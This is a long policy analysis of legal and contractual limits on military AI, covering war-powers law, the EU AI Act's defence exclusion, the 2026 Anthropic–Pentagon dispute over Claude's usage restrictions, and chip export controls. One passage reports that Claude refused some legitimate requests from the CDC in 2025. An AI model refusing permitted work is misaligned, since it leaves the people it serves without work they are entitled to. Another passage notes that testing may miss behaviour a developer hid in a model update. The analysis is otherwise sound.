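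The statute does not define hostilities, and presidents have read the word narrowly when few Americans were in danger. In 2011 the Obama administration kept US forces, including armed drones, in the Libya air campaign past the 60th day without authorisation. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, told senators that the operation fell short of hostilities because the mission, the exposure of US forces, the risk of escalation and the military means were all limited. In autumn 2025 the Trump administration made a similar argument about its strikes on suspected drug boats. Drones carried out most of the strikes, and the boats' crews could not endanger American personnel.

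If the War Powers Resolution applies only when Americans are in danger, an uncrewed fleet could fight for a year without starting the law's 60-day clock. The text gives this reading some support, since it refers to introducing "United States Armed Forces", and a drone is equipment rather than a member of the forces. But the law's purpose supports a broader reading, because an uncrewed vessel that sinks a foreign warship can bring the country into a war as surely as a crewed one. The House committee that drafted the law in 1973 chose "hostilities" because the word was broader than "armed conflict", and meant it to include confrontations in which nobody had yet fired a shot.

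Koh's own test also favours counting the vessel's attack as hostilities, at least against a strong opponent. A nuclear-armed state whose patrol boat has just been hit can do far more to the United States than Libya's government could in 2011, so the risk of escalation is high even though no American was exposed to danger. The best reading is that an exchange of fire between a rival's forces and American drones counts as hostilities, and that a single mistaken shot may also count if more fighting seems likely.

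The statute fits AI agents' operations in computer networks less well, because these operations don't send forces anywhere. A separate law requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours, but it does not limit how long the operations may last. An agent could therefore keep disrupting a rival's radar network for months without a vote in Congress.

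A bill that Senators Chris Murphy, Mike Lee and Bernie Sanders introduced in 2021 would have settled much of this. It defined hostilities to include lethal force "irrespective of the domain", whether or not it was used remotely. Congress did not pass the bill. Adopting its definition now would modestly reduce the incentives for war, because exempting uncrewed weapons from the 60-day limit makes them politically even easier to use.

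The clock is a limited safeguard. An exchange of fire between two autonomous fleets could be over long before the report was due, so the law can only affect whether the government keeps fighting, and even that limit is weakly enforced. Courts have usually declined to rule on such disputes. Congress can order a withdrawal by resolution, but the president can veto it, as Trump did over Yemen in 2019 and Iran in 2020. The compromise defence bill for 2027 contains no limits on the current war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

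### Civilian AI laws leave the military out

The European Union's AI Act, the most extensive civilian law on AI, excludes systems that are placed on the market or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them (Article 2(3)). Its requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, therefore do not fill these gaps for these systems. The Act's preamble explains that defence remains the responsibility of member states and that international law is the more suitable framework for it.

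Because of the word "exclusively", the Act still covers some systems that armed forces also use. A company that sells the same image-recognition system to ports and navies must meet the Act's requirements for the civilian product, and the navy may benefit from the documentation. If a police force later borrows a military surveillance system, the Act applies to that use. The Act does not cover a targeting program built only for an army, or an army's own use of a commercial chatbot to plan an attack.

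The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights has an even broader exclusion. Article 3(4) places "matters relating to national defence" outside the convention's scope. Negotiators had little room to do otherwise, because the organisation's founding statute of 1949 excludes defence from its work.

These exclusions are defensible because the officials who enforce the AI Act mostly supervise products and markets, have no access to secret weapons, and would be poorly placed to judge a missile's guidance. But the exclusions work only if other laws regulate military AI. Article 36 covers autonomous weapons only in part, and often no law covers decision-support systems. A French hospital that buys software to rank emergency patients has to follow more detailed legislation on AI than a general staff that buys software to rank targets. Member states could correct this with national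 laws that copy the Act's duties on records and testing and assign enforcement to a military inspectorate with security clearance.

### Britain, Germany and China

Britain is bound by Article 36 and has a standing process for weapon reviews. In November 2024, its defence ministry also issued a directive on dependable AI. The directive is better designed than the American one in that it covers military AI in general, not just weapons. But like the American one, it is an internal policy, and Parliament has less power over war than Congress does. Governments have often sought a vote before major operations since 2003, but no statute requires one, and Theresa May ordered strikes on Syria in 2018 without one.

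Germany's legislature has much more control. A 2005 law generally requires the Bundestag's consent before German soldiers take part in armed operations abroad, rather than 60 days afterwards. But the law refers to soldiers, so, as with the War Powers Resolution, it is unclear whether it covers a vessel that carries none. An operator in Germany might count as taking part, but if the vessel chose its own targets, the government could argue that no soldier took part.

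China has joined Additional Protocol I, so Article 36 binds it as well, but it publishes very little about how it reviews weapons. Its civilian AI rules do not cover military use. The 2023 measures on generative AI apply to services offered to the public, and the Data Security Law of 2021 leaves military data to the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces and is chaired by Xi Jinping. The commission also writes the military's regulations. It is formally responsible to the National People's Congress, but deputies do not question generals about failed tests, and no independent press reports the failures.

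Xi could therefore impose a strict limit on autonomous weapons in a day, and commanders would probably take it seriously, since the Communist Party has always insisted on controlling the armed forces. But he could lift it just as quickly without anyone abroad noticing. An American limit takes longer to adopt, and people argue about it in public for months, but this publicity means that China would soon learn if Congress repealed it. As a result, American law can reassure Beijing more than Chinese law can reassure Washington. This difference is the source of the most common complaint about such laws.

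### Does restraint at home only help the other side?

One objection is that such a law would slow the US Navy but not China's. If American ships must wait for a human order and Chinese ships need not, the American ships may lose every fast engagement. Jamming could also block the order and stop them from firing at all. Safer procedures would not make a country safe if they caused it to lose wars, and a visible weakness might tempt a rival to attack.

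This is a serious argument against some limits, chiefly a rule that a person must approve every shot in all circumstances, but it does not apply to all of them. Better testing that halved the error rate of the 40 vessels in the earlier example would prevent about 17 mistaken attacks a year, whatever the rival did. Mistakes by automated weapons also kill a country's own side. The United States gained nothing from lacking a better check during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when its Patriot missile batteries misidentified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 as missiles and shot them down, killing all three aircrew.

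Record-keeping, incident reporting and faster notice to Congress barely hinder forces in combat. Testing takes time, which matters during a war, and this is a reason to keep waivers but make them short. A rule on human approval can be limited to periods outside armed conflict, when losing an uncrewed boat harms a navy least. The rule is then only a small handicap, and it prevents the kind of incident that starts wars.

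A country can also make its domestic limits conditional on what rivals do. In 1992 Congress passed a law that restricted American nuclear tests and would end them altogether after September 1996, "unless a foreign state conducts a nuclear test after this date". Moscow had announced a moratorium the year before. Under the statute, other governments knew that they would lose American restraint by testing, and the United States would not remain bound alone. France and China still tested after the law passed, but both had stopped by the time the final ban was due, and they signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996. The American law's contribution is hard to judge because the Cold War had just ended and a treaty was already under negotiation.

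A similar law could forbid American vessels in peacetime to fire on crewed ships without a human order, and lift the ban if a rival's vessels did so. The event that lifts the ban has to be one that others can observe, as seismologists can observe a nuclear test from the other side of the world. Nobody can detect that a rival has switched on an autonomous mode in port. If the ban lapsed whenever intelligence agencies suspected such a mode, it would probably lapse within a year, since suspicion arises easily and the agencies' evidence would be secret. A rival would have a clearer reason to hold back if the ban lapsed after an observed attack, or after armed drones entered an agreed zone.

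Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed statute on autonomous weapons should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to reconsider rules that may be out of date. This is sensible for untried rules on a fast-moving technology, but a rival will not change its own forces in response to a promise that may lapse so soon. Congress could let the technical standards expire but keep the ban on peacetime attacks without a human order, since that ban does not depend on how the software works.

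## Contract terms and export controls on military AI

Private companies build the most capable AI models that armed forces use, so a government can limit military AI through its suppliers as well as by giving orders to its officers. Contracts set the terms on which a company supplies its own government, and export controls determine what it may supply abroad. Either can cover software that the law on weapons leaves out, such as a program that helps officers judge which boats are hostile.

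### What a contract can require

A usage restriction forbids the customer from using a product in certain ways. For instance, the company that sells the navy its advisory program could forbid the navy from connecting the program to a launcher that fires without a human order. The contract could also require the company to test each update on recorded encounters and report every boat that the new version labels differently. It could require the navy to log what the program displayed, so that investigators can later establish why an officer fired.

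Without a right to audit, an AI supplier has to take a military customer's word that it is following the contract. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes such a case, in which the AI company Anthropic restricted military use of its model Claude by contract but could not enforce the limits technically or see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. Most armed forces would not let a company's staff read their war plans, but they might accept an auditor with a security clearance who reports only whether they complied.

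A developer can also train a model to refuse certain requests. This requires no auditor, but the model may also refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic had to arrange a fix. A refusal during an air raid could lead to deaths, so commanders reasonably want to know in advance what a model will refuse to do.

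Breaches of military AI contracts are hard to remedy. A supplier that discovers one would normally stop the service, but no navy wants to lose its software in a battle. The contract could instead rule out suspension during operations and let the supplier withhold the next version or report the breach to a committee of the legislature.

A government that wants a contract restriction removed can renegotiate or buy from another supplier. US federal contracts normally let the government end them at its convenience. In 2026 the Pentagon took much stronger measures than these.

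### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the mass surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

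Of the restrictions in Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon, only the one on autonomous warfare bears directly on the risk of war, and it did not cover many military uses. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They did not prohibit a planner from asking Claude for options in a crisis, as long as a person then made the decision.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. He said that if the company refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal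 agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk, and officials then ordered its products removed from the Pentagon's systems within 180 days.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. It argued that the government was punishing it for its public statements, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had stretched laws meant for saboteurs. The Pentagon replied that a supplier willing to block lawful uses might also alter its model. It cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a military operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) says media reports in the record identified the operation as the January raid that captured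 Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Fortune's *Judge* (2026) reports that government lawyers also called AI models "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware.

The courts reached opposite results.

| Issue | District court in California, 27 August 2026 | Court of appeals in Washington (D.C. Circuit), 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 of Title 10, on the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" a system | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the majority read as covering manipulation by any person |
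| Was Anthropic a supply chain risk? | No, since nothing suggested it would sabotage its model | Yes, whatever its motives |
| Free speech | The government retaliated against public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Notice | The government should have heard the company first | A hearing afterwards was enough |
| Outcome | Set aside the designation and the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic | Left its designation in force, by two votes to one |

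Part of the disagreement was about whether Anthropic could interfere with models the Pentagon used. Judge Rita Lin in California found that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a model once it was running on the Pentagon's systems, and that the government tested each new version before using it. By then the government had largely dropped its claim about a remote switch and argued instead that Anthropic might corrupt an update. Lin also doubted that officials believed in the danger, because the day after the designation the Pentagon's negotiator had written to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

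The D.C. Circuit's majority thought that Anthropic's control over updates was enough to meet the definition of a risk, which "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the 2018 law was aimed at deception, not at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

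Testing a model update can miss behaviour that the developer has deliberately hidden, so a military that depends on a model has to trust whoever trains it. But that is also true of every other supplier, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque model. A rule based on a developer's ability to retrain its model would let a secretary exclude any AI company that declines a contract term.

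On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A bipartisan group of former officials supported the request and warned that the decision would "threaten all defense contractors", according to Vincent (2026) in DefenseScoop. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, so only one of the two designations remained in force going into December 2026. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since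 2018.

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work to other models by 10 September, including all the work on Maven, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. A supplier's restriction lasts only as long as the customer needs that supplier, and the Pentagon now intends to use several suppliers at once.

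### What other companies accepted

OpenAI agreed terms with the Pentagon within hours of the government's measures against Anthropic. The contract extracts that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. They also bar the models from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. The clause adds little to the existing rules, and the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, does not require a person to approve every shot. OpenAI said the contract refers to those rules as they stood at signing, so later changes would not loosen the limit. If so, the clause could matter, because the Pentagon has been rewriting the directive.

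OpenAI relied more on how it delivers the model. It agreed to run its models only in the cloud, to keep its own safety software in place and to involve its own staff with security clearances. The cloud-only term limits some autonomous weapons, because a drone without a reliable radio link cannot easily depend on a model in a distant data centre. It does not restrict use by a planner at headquarters with a good connection. In an internal memo that the California court describes, Amodei dismissed the agreed safety layer as "safety theater".

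Less is public about the terms that Google and Elon Musk's company xAI accepted, although their models also run on the Pentagon's general AI platform. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon's many other vendors had never raised such concerns.

### Who should set the limits

The case for leaving these decisions to the government rests on accountability, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. The America First Policy Institute's brief in support of the Pentagon, summarised in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that officials who answer to the president and the public must decide how to conduct a war. A supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. The D.C. Circuit's majority took a similar view, writing that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the risks (Stanciuc,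 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Limits set by companies also do little to reassure a rival. China cannot read the Pentagon's contracts, and a company can drop its terms after a bad quarter or a change of management. Letting suppliers forbid uses they consider too dangerous also lets them forbid uses they merely dislike. For example, one company could refuse to let its software support the defence of Taiwan, and another could refuse to let its software support arms inspections.

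But a contract that permits "all lawful uses" restricts the military only as much as the law does, and the law has large gaps. No American statute prohibits a general from asking a chatbot to rank nuclear options. The officials who want a restriction removed also belong to the executive branch, and Congress, which is also elected, has often not considered the question. A supplier's restriction can prevent a dangerous use while Congress decides.

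A supplier's strongest reason for restricting how a product is used is that the product is not fit for the task. An engine maker can state the temperature above which its engine fails without claiming authority over the air force. Anthropic's position on autonomous warfare was largely of this kind, since it rested on how Claude behaves in tests. Its objection to mass surveillance depended more on a view about what the law should be, which a legislature is better placed to decide.

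The dispute may also make suppliers less willing to report faults. The Pentagon treated an executive's question about an operation as a reason for distrust, although Amodei had confirmed that Anthropic did not object to that use. In a brief to the California court, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that such punishment would discourage professional debate about misuse. An engineer who notices that a model misreads radar tracks should be able to tell the navy without risking the company's contracts.

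Congress could write standard clauses into procurement law requiring every supplier to test updates, keep logs and accept an audit. No company would then lose a contract by insisting on these terms. The same law could protect suppliers that report a defect in good faith, while leaving decisions about particular operations to the government.

### What export controls cover

The Arms Trade Treaty, in force since 2014, requires its more than 110 parties to assess the risks before they export conventional weapons, including whether the weapons "would contribute to or undermine peace and security". A state must refuse the export if the risk of harm is overriding. The treaty is one of the few binding instruments that directly address whether a weapon could help cause a war.

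The Arms Trade Treaty has limited reach over AI. It covers tanks, combat aircraft, warships, missiles and a few other types of weapon, along with their ammunition and some parts, but it does not mention software. A country has to assess the export of an armed drone with a targeting program installed, but probably not the export of the program alone. Even an armed vessel like State A's might not be covered, because the treaty's minimum definition of a warship starts at 500 tonnes, unless a smaller vessel can launch torpedoes or missiles with a range of at least 25 km. China joined in 2020, but the United States never ratified the treaty, and Russia, India and Pakistan have not signed it.

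The Wassenaar Arrangement covers more technology but is not legally binding. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia, India and Ukraine, but not China, Pakistan or Israel. They agree on lists of military and dual-use goods, and each member then controls exports under its own law and tells the others about certain sales and refusals. The military list includes software specially designed for military use, such as command and intelligence programs, so a system built to pick targets would normally need an export licence.

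General-purpose models mostly fall outside the Wassenaar lists because nobody designed them specifically for war. The lists also exempt publicly available software. An army can therefore download an open model, train it on its own radar data and end up with a system that it could not have bought without a licence. Members add items by consensus, which has been difficult to reach since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The United States and its allies have separately adopted some new controls, such as those on quantum computers.

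### Controls on chips and models

The main American controls apply to the chips that train and run AI models. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. The rules measure a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a score of roughly 15,800, far above the main threshold of 4,800. Nvidia designed the H20, with a score of about 2,400, to stay below that threshold.

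US policy has changed several times since. The government blocked sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again that summer. In January 2026 it agreed to consider licences case by case for the H200, which scores about the same as the H100. A rule from January 2025 would have controlled the most powerful closed models themselves (those their developers do not publish), but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

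Chip controls are an imprecise way to limit weapons. They make it more expensive to train large models and to run many copies of them, which could hinder satellite image analysis or the software that advises a general staff. They hardly affect a small drone, which needs only a few modest chips. Investigators have repeatedly found ordinary Western electronics in Russian and Iranian drones that Ukraine shot down.

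China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. The draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. A Chinese company would need permission to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. China's commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters have to register transfers of the listed technologies in advance.

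The draft would do little to slow the military use of Chinese models that anyone can already download. Its registration rule may be more useful. If an agent running on a Chinese model broke into a foreign power grid, Beijing would have a record of which customers abroad had received that technology, and could answer urgent questions about the attack sooner.

### Could controls make war more likely?

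Export controls can reduce the risk of war by keeping destabilising systems out of tense regions. If nobody sells India or Pakistan software that finds mobile missile launchers, each has less reason to fear a disarming first strike. Export controls work best when there are few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and it has never delivered one to China. Buyers go elsewhere when there are many suppliers. Jordan bought Chinese armed drones after the United States declined to sell it American ones.

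Export controls can also make war more likely, because a state that expects to fall behind may prefer to fight early. Suppose a government disputes something worth 100 with a rival and would suffer losses worth 15 in a war. It thinks it has a 50% chance of winning today, so war now is worth 50 − 15 = 35. Without export controls, it expects its chance to fall to 45% in five years. It could still use the threat of war to get a settlement worth at least 45 − 15 = 30, and five years of peace are worth another 10. Waiting is worth 40, more than war now, so it waits. If controls would cut its later chance to 30%, waiting is worth only 30 − 15 + 10 = 25, and war now looks better.

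The rival could try to prevent this by promising not to exploit its growing advantage, but the weaker state could not hold it to the promise. If war would be catastrophic, however, the government does better to wait. If the damage to it from a nuclear war would be 200, war now is worth −150, which is worse than waiting and later giving up everything in dispute. The more realistic dangers between the United States and China are therefore attacks that one side expects to stay limited, such as sabotage of data centres.

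Japan in 1941 is the standard warning that export controls can provoke war, though the parallel with AI chips is imperfect. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, the United States froze Japan's assets, which in practice cut off the American oil that made up most of Japan's supply. The navy had reserves for perhaps two years, and its leaders argued that it would grow weaker every month. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December. But Japan had already been fighting in China for four years, and the embargo was a response to its expansion. A chip shortage also creates less urgency than an oil shortage, because it mainly slows future systems, while existing ships need oil to move.

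The Cold War is a more encouraging precedent. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union fell far behind in computing, and in the 1980s its chief of staff, Nikolai Ogarkov, complained publicly about the gap. But the Soviet Union did not start a war over it. Nuclear deterrence probably explains much of that restraint. On this evidence, technology controls alone are unlikely to push a nuclear power into a major war, though they could add to the pressure for war in a crisis with other causes.

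Taiwan's factories make most of the world's advanced chips. While China can buy them, an invasion that wrecked the factories would cut off China's own supply, which adds to c, the cost of striking first in the earlier calculation. Stricter export controls reduce c by leaving China with less supply to lose. This effect is probably modest, since an invasion would do China enormous harm anyway, but it weakens the argument that stricter controls always make Taiwan safer.

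Export controls can also reduce the fear of decline in the state that imposes them. If the United States expected China to overtake it, it would have reasons to act before that happened, and controls that preserve its lead weaken those reasons. But the same controls make China more afraid of decline, so whether they make the world safer depends on which government is more likely to act on that fear.

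Governments could keep more of the benefit of export controls by restricting specific dangerous systems, such as software for tracking submarines, and by refusing to export them to either side of a regional rivalry. Broad limits on chips are more likely to look like an attempt to keep a whole country weak. A government that imposes them should state the conditions for lifting them, so that the other side has something to gain by waiting.
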